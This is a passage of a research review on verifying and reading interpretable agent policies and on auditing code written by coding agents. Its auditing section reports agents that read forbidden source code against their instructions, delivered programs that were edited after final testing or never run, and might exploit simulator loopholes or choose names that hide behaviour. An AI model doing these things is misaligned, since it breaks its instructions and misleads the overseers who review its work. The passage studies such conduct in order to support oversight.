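A program without loops is no harder to verify than a tree of the same size, as long as its conditions and formulas are linear. Loops make verification harder because the number of iterations isn't known in advance.

Proving that the Karel loop "while the front is clear, move" ends requires a ranking function, a number that falls with every pass and can't fall forever. The number of free cells ahead works, since each move reduces it by one and it can't drop below zero. The proof covers corridors of any length. Abate describes ranking functions as another kind of certificate, so a computer can search for them in the same way as for Lyapunov functions.

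Some loops have no ranking function. For example, "While there is no marker here, follow the wall" runs forever if the only marker is in the middle of the room. If a solver fails to find a ranking function, the loop may be faulty, or the search may not have been good enough.

A simpler option is to limit the number of passes through the loop, for example to 100. The solver can then treat the loop as 100 copies of the same code. If that code contains one if-statement, there are up to 2^100^ paths through the copies. Solvers can rule out many paths at once, but they can still fail to verify a modest program.

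Python makes verification harder because the type of a variable can change while the program runs, and a short line may call a large library. Most work on automatic verification concerns other languages. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the 15th annual competition for automatic verification tools. SV-LIB is a newer format for verification problems. Proving something about a Python policy will probably require translating the important part into a simpler language and showing that the translation behaves the same way.

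For tasks with few states, it is easier to have the model checker run the Python program in every reachable state, as Gross does with networks. The checker doesn't need to analyze the code, so loops and libraries cause no difficulty as long as the program always finishes. But a program that records a map of everywhere it has been can quickly produce too many states to check, because every possible map counts as a different state.

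Planners are the hardest programs to verify. The Ant program tries dozens of random corrections in a physics simulator before each step. To prove that the robot never falls, a solver would have to cover every possible set of random corrections and reason about the simulated contact forces for each one. Proving that the joint commands stay within the limits in the code would be much easier, but the robot could still fall.

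An alternative is to leave the planner unverified and put a small program, called a shield, between it and the robot. The shield replaces any action that could lead to an unsafe state. The proof then only has to cover the shield and the model of the robot, whatever the planner does. König and colleagues note that the shield has to be provably safe and stay in place whenever the policy runs. For a walking robot, the shield also needs a safe action for every situation the planner can get the robot into, and finding one mid-stumble may be as hard as the original problem.

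## Using readable policies to oversee agents

A proof covers only the properties someone specified. Reading a policy can also reveal problems nobody was looking for, such as a rule that works only because the goal never moves. How much a reader can learn this way depends on whether the agent actually runs the policy being read.

### Reading the policy or reading a copy

A tree or program can replace the network, so that people read the same rules the agent follows. Alternatively, the network can stay in control while people read a tree extracted from it, called a surrogate. Using a surrogate doesn't reduce the agent's return, because the network still chooses every action. But what people learn from the surrogate may not be true of the network.

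A surrogate with 98% fidelity, about the same as Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees, will disagree with the network about 20 times over 1,000 steps.

Some disagreements between a surrogate and the network it imitates are harmless because both actions are equally good. Harmful ones are easy to miss because fidelity, the rate at which the two agree, mostly reflects common situations. Suppose a delivery robot's network brakes in 1% of the states the robot encounters. A surrogate that never brakes but otherwise matches the network still agrees with it 99% of the time, and a person reading the surrogate would find no rule about braking.

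The surrogate may miss rare behavior. If the network does something dangerous in one state in 10,000, a record of 5,000 states has about a 61% chance of containing no example. A much longer record might contain a few, but a tree limited to 32 leaves is unlikely to include a leaf for them. A surrogate with no dangerous rules is therefore weak evidence that the network is safe.

Checking agreement separately for each action catches some of these gaps. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) extracts logical rules from records of an agent's behavior and calculates an "activation rate," which measures how well the rules for each action match what the agent does. Such a check would expose the missing braking rule, but it can't detect behavior that the records don't contain.

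Replacing the network with a readable policy removes the problem, but the readable policy may earn a lower return. Marton and colleagues compared the return of each trained policy with the return of the tree that people would read, and divided the drop by the spread of the results. On this scale, a drop above 0.8 counts as large. Trees extracted from networks dropped by 3.4 at depth 5 and 2.5 at depth 8, while SYMPOL's trees showed no drop because SYMPOL trains the tree itself. They conclude that people reading an extracted tree can't be sure they are interpreting the original policy. The scale makes a small drop look large when the results are very consistent, but the conclusion holds for any surrogate that behaves differently from its network.

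Surrogates are still useful for deciding what to test. If a surrogate for the delivery robot speeds up near glass doors, someone can put the real robot in front of one, which gives evidence about the network itself. Running a surrogate beside the network and raising an alarm when they disagree is less promising. At 50 decisions a second, a surrogate that matches the network 98% of the time would set off about one alarm every second.

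### Can people read them?

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three cart-pole policies on paper: a tree, a rule list (a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action) and a small neural network. For each policy, participants had to work out which way it would push the cart in five given states. They were significantly faster with the tree and the rule list, and rated both as easier to interpret and use.

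The network in this comparison had been simplified by rounding its weights to make the arithmetic manageable. When the participants saw the full network afterward, they consistently said they would have given up on it. But the comparison is based on speed and ratings, not accuracy. It also tests only whether people can follow a policy's instructions one state at a time, while an overseer needs to understand the overall behavior those instructions produce.

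Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, came closer to addressing that question. In their version of the game Minecraft, an AI teammate gathers and crafts materials while a person builds a house with them. Two small decision trees, which the researchers designed by hand, control the teammate. One infers what the person is doing, and the other uses that inference to choose the teammate's next action. Each tree has a depth of two and four leaves.

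In the first experiment, 48 people watched three episodes of about ten minutes each. One had no explanation, one showed a short phrase with the trees' current output, and one showed the trees with the active path highlighted. Every two minutes, the display went blank and the viewers answered multiple-choice questions about the current situation, how the teammate makes decisions, and what it would do next or with different inputs.

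In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built the house with the teammate as quickly as they could. The researchers divided them into novices and experts by how fast they had built the same house alone.

| Measure | Short phrase | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers: knowing the current situation | No difference | No difference |
| Viewers: understanding how the teammate decides | Better | Better |
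| Viewers: predicting what it will do | No significant gain | Better |
| 13 novices: building time | Faster | No gain |
| 17 experts: building time | Slower (both explanations combined) | Slower (both explanations combined) |

Trees gave people the best understanding when they were only watching, but didn't help when they also had to build a house. Experts were also slower when the display included the tree that predicts their own actions. Paleja and colleagues suspect that the explanations took more of experts' attention than they were worth, since the teammate already behaved much as an expert would expect. Someone who reviews a policy before deployment is in roughly the same position as the people who only watched. An operator who has to step in while the agent is running is closer to the people building the house, and for that job a one-line status message may be better than a tree.

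The second experiment is small, and the researchers split the players only after noticing two clusters in their solo building times, so the exact pattern may not replicate. The result is still a good reason to doubt that a more complete explanation is always more useful.

The players' opinions are more worrying for oversight, because they suggest that showing people a tree can raise their trust in an agent without helping them work better with it. Players rated the teammate as more intelligent and a better partner when they could see its trees, even though the trees made neither group faster. Those who saw only the tree for the teammate's own actions also trusted it more. The players believed they were working with three different agents, but all three ran the same program.

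These trees contained three questions each, while SYMPOL's trees average about 50 nodes and many of the extracted trees that match their teachers have hundreds. Paleja and colleagues did not vary the size of the trees, though they call doing so an important next step. Their results therefore don't show at what size the viewers' advantage would disappear.

Most recent work on readable policies uses substitutes for this kind of test. Marton and colleagues counted nodes, Kohler and colleagues measured running time and file size, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues asked language models. *Scheduling That Speaks* describes its programs as ones people can understand, verify and edit, and Garnier and colleagues call their flow controllers "directly inspectable," but neither paper tested these claims with people.

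Veronese and colleagues defend measures that need no human subjects, arguing that user studies are subjective and give inconsistent results across groups. The Minecraft results do differ between groups, but someone designing a display for novices and experts needs to know about that difference. A measure calculated from the rules alone can show that the rules match the agent's behavior, but it can't show that anyone understands them.

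A more direct test would be to plant a fault in a policy and count how many readers find it. Neither of the two studies with people did this.

### Faults that reading has exposed

The evidence that people can find faults by reading a policy comes from individual cases. The clearest is Marton and colleagues' lava grid, where the tree had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava. Each node tests whether a given object is on a specific square near the agent. Together, the nodes make the agent follow the wall by keeping an empty square on its left. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner, and following the wall happened to lead there.

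Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent has learned a real skill but uses it for something other than the intended goal. The problem was not visible in the return, because the tree solved the training task every time. After reading the tree, Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck, as they expected. They then trained a new tree with both in random positions. The new tree includes rules for recognizing the goal and walking into it, and it solved the randomized grids.

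In the other well-known case, Delfosse and colleagues found from a Pong tree that the agent was following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. In both cases, neural policies had the same fault. The trees had learned from a task that offered the same shortcut, though they were not copies of those networks. This suggests a use for readable policies even when a network will perform the task. Someone can train a small tree on the same task, read it to see which shortcuts the task rewards, and then test whether the network uses them too.

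A third case shows how two readers can draw different conclusions from one tree. Silva and colleagues trained a decision-tree policy for two drones that track a pair of wildfires on a map. The tree never uses the actions "south" and "east." Silva and colleagues explain that the simulated fires always spread from southeast to northwest, so the drones don't need to fly back. The tree also scored far better than their best network. A person responsible for real drones would see a problem, though. A drone that overshoots the fire can only wait for it to catch up, and a change in the wind could leave both drones on the wrong side. The problem couldn't show up in the training scores, because every training fire spread in the same direction.

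These cases are all successes, and nobody counted the faults that readers overlooked. The readers were also experts with a good idea of what to look for. The lava grid, for example, was designed to test whether agents misgeneralize.

### Changing a policy by hand

A reader who finds a fault in a tree can often fix it directly, as Bastani and colleagues did in toy Pong. Editing the action at one leaf changes the policy only in the states that reach that leaf. The return changes by the number of times the edited policy reaches the leaf, multiplied by how much better the new action is there on average.

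Editing a leaf is risky mainly because the number of visits to that leaf depends on the edited policy, so records from the old policy don't contain it. Suppose a leaf makes a robot turn right in a corner, and someone changes it to turn left. If another leaf then turns the robot back to the right, the robot will keep returning to the edited leaf forever, even though each rule may look sensible on its own.

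Programs with weighted sums are easy to edit in some ways and hard in others. Take the factory program from *Scheduling That Speaks*, and suppose a manager wants to prefer jobs with few operations left only when more than half of the machines are free. One extra condition does this:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    take the job with the most work remaining
else if AM - 0.5 > 0:                                  (new)
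    if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
        take the job with the fewest operations remaining
    else:
        take the job with the shortest next operation
else:
    take the job with the shortest next operation
```

The new line uses only AM, the share of free machines, so the manager can explain it to anyone on the floor. It also stays within the policy language, because every condition still compares a weighted sum with zero.

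Changing the first condition is harder because it contains six numbers that could be adjusted. Suppose AO is 0.2, ST is 0.9 and the other inputs are 0.5. The sum is −0.86, and the manager thinks the program should take the job with the most work remaining. Either raising the constant from 1.00 to 1.87 or weakening the last weight from −1.84 to −0.88 would make it do so. The two edits give the same decision here but different decisions in other situations. The manager can't tell from the program which edit is better, and would have to run both on many days of orders.

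There is little direct evidence on how well people edit readable policies. The best example is the non-experts who improved LEAPS's Karel programs, and there seem to have been only three of them. Weng warns that a rule that fixes one failure can make the policy fail in a situation it used to handle, and that a change to a shared function can affect every rule that calls it without the editor noticing. Weng recommends writing a test, such as a replay on a fixed seed, for each thing the policy can already do, and rerunning all the tests after every edit.

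Readers can also check their understanding of a program by editing it. Garnier and colleagues describe a controller for turbulent flow in a channel that takes the velocities measured along each wall, rescales them, adds them with two weights, smooths the result and subtracts its average. When they removed the steps one at a time, every removal lowered the score. Without the rescaling, which a reader might have dismissed as routine tidying, the score collapsed to between 0.02 and 0.05, so the controller depends on how each measurement compares with the others along the wall rather than on its absolute value.

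### Auditing code written by an agent

Code from a coding agent needs to be read more suspiciously, because the agent may have fitted the program to its own tests or used information it wasn't supposed to have.

Unexplained numbers are a good place to start an audit. Weng's Breakout program contains two branches that apply only when the score is at least 432. This is the score for clearing the first wall of bricks, but an auditor who didn't know that should wonder whether Codex had memorized something about the end of the game. In the version that plays from images, Codex removed this limit from one of the branches and the program still reached the maximum score, so the special case was harmless and at least partly unnecessary.

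An auditor can search the code for every place where it compares the score, the step count, the seed or the name of a map with a fixed number or word. Changing that number or word and rerunning the program on new seeds shows whether the result depends on it. This search would have found the branches for particular seeds in Weng's early VizDoom programs and the 86 fixed moves in Montezuma's Revenge.

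An agent's use of forbidden information is harder to detect. In Huang and Xiao's dungeon game, agents read the game's source code in 30 of 292 trials, although the instructions discouraged it. The programs from those trials did no better than the others by any statistical measure. An auditor may not be able to tell from the finished program whether the agent read the source code, because a rule learned that way can be identical to one learned by playing. The auditor therefore needs a log of the commands the agent ran.

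An auditor can also use the log to check whether the agent tested the program it delivered. Huang and Xiao used logs to rebuild the intermediate versions of each program, and accepted a reconstruction only if its last version matched the delivered file byte for byte. In two sessions, GPT-6 Astra edited its program after the final round of tests and then tried it on just one seed before delivering it. In StarCraft II and Civilization, 12 sessions ended without a new full-length test of the delivered program, and in seven of those the agent had never run that exact file. The models' private reasoning is mostly missing from the logs, so an auditor can see what the agent did but has to guess why.

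Garnier and colleagues check programs before running them. They reject any controller that uses hidden variables, trained networks or copies of the simulator, and any that changes the reward or bypasses the official controls. The coding agent receives a record of each rejected program and can propose another. Garnier and colleagues consider such checks essential because an agent might otherwise exploit a loophole in the simulator instead of learning to control the flow.

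Checks of a policy's source code can also miss violations. Python code can assemble the name of a hidden variable while it runs, so the name never appears in the source. It can also be unclear whether a policy breaks a rule. Garnier and colleagues prohibit opaque learned policies, but they accepted a drag controller that multiplies the sensor readings by a long list of fitted weights.

Names can mislead a reader too. Garnier and colleagues label their controller for a rotating cylinder a PID controller. Rewritten with its constants filled in, it looks like this:

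```
lift    = average of first half of sensors - average of second half
change  = lift - previous lift
total   = sum of lift so far
command = 0.014 + 1.0*lift + 0.60*change - 0*total
        + 0.005*sin(2*pi*0.055*time)
```

The accumulated error, one of the three terms in a PID controller, has a weight of zero here, so the program keeps a running total that never affects the command. Someone who trusted the label would expect the controller to correct a small error that persists for a long time, and this term can't do that. The name "lift" is also an assumption. The quantity is just the difference between two halves of a list, and whether it follows the lift on the cylinder depends on where the sensors are. (Garnier and colleagues do call it a lift proxy.)

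These labels are harmless, but a coding agent could just as easily choose names that hide something important. An auditor can easily guard against this by replacing the names with neutral ones before reading. However, this makes a short program slower to read and a 500-line program nearly unreadable, so it suits only the most important parts. For a program that long, the auditor may have to rely on another language model to explain the code, and that explanation also needs checking.

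### How much the source code is worth

Even a long program might be worth having if the alternative is to guess the agent's rules by watching it. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models can infer an agent's rules from its behavior. It uses 75 programs that language models had written for earlier tournaments, 15 for each of five games, including poker, a snake game and a tank battle. The median program length ranged from 74 to 234 lines, depending on the game.

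The model being tested never sees the hidden program. It begins with a simple starter program and has five rounds to turn it into a copy. In each round, it receives records of 20 games that the hidden program played. It can also write up to five opponents of its own, designed to force the hidden program into revealing situations. Rahmani and colleagues then give both programs the same new states and measure how different their actions are, from 0 for identical to 1. The share of the gap that the model closes is

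$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{D_{\min}}{D_0}$$

where *D*~0~ is the starter program's average distance from the hidden program, and *D*~min~ is the smallest distance the model achieved in any round. If the starter's distance is 0.50 and the best copy's is 0.15, the model has closed 70% of the gap.

Twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of the gap on average, with GPT-5 closing the most. No model made a nearly perfect copy of more than 7 of the 75 programs. These results slightly overstate the quality of the final copies because they count each model's best round. Depending on the model, the final copy was worse than an earlier one for 16% to 55% of the programs.

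Designing experiments gave limited gains. GPT-5's average distance was 0.15 when it designed its own opponents and 0.16 when it did not. DeepSeek v4 Pro improved from 0.26 to 0.20, and two weaker models gained nothing on average. GPT-5 wrote opponents that would survive for a long time and so expose the hidden program to many situations, while GPT-5.4-mini often wrote ones that stood still. Replacing the game records with written summaries raised GPT-5.4-mini's average distance from 0.23 to 0.35.

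Newer models will probably do better. GPT-5.5's average distance fell from 0.15 to 0.08 when it ran in Codex with high reasoning effort instead of in a minimal setup with low effort.

However, these scores cover only the states that came up in games. A hidden program could contain a branch that applies only on step 900 against one particular opponent, and a copy without that branch could still score almost perfectly. Someone with the source code can find the branch. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that rare states may matter disproportionately, and that different programs can behave almost identically in a limited number of games. Their hidden programs are also easier to copy than agents might be in practice, because they don't adapt to being probed or conceal their strategy.

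Rahmani and colleagues also tested how much a program's source code helps an opponent. Five language models wrote programs to beat 20 of the hidden programs, given the rules of the game alone, a reconstructed copy of the opponent's code, or the true source code. All five won most often with the true source and least often with only the rules. The weaker models gained the most, because the stronger ones could find good strategies through repeated play. The experiment shows that language models, at least, can use both real and reconstructed code, though beating a program is a different task from spotting its faults.

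### Agents that don't fit in a tree

All these methods need a task that a tree or program of manageable size can perform. No known method can turn a general language-model agent, such as the ones that wrote these programs, into a small tree or program. Extraction works with a fixed list of inputs and a limited set of actions, but a language-model agent can receive any text and can write more text or run arbitrary commands, so it isn't clear what the nodes of a tree would test.

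A tree could imitate one narrow decision, such as whether an agent approves a refund given the price, the date and the customer's history. The tree would have all the weaknesses of a surrogate, and it wouldn't show what the agent does outside refunds. Reading a program that an agent wrote has a similar limit. An auditor who approves a StarCraft II program has learned about that program but still doesn't know what the agent will write next.

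Perception is another obstacle. Weng can't imagine a coding agent writing Python that solves ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs, without using a neural network. For robots, Weng suggests using small networks to estimate where things are, readable code to handle the rules, safety limits and recovery from errors, and a language-model agent to revise the code from time to time. Weng has not built such a robot. People could read its safety limits, but they would have to read them again after every revision, and the limits would not protect a person whose position the networks misjudged.
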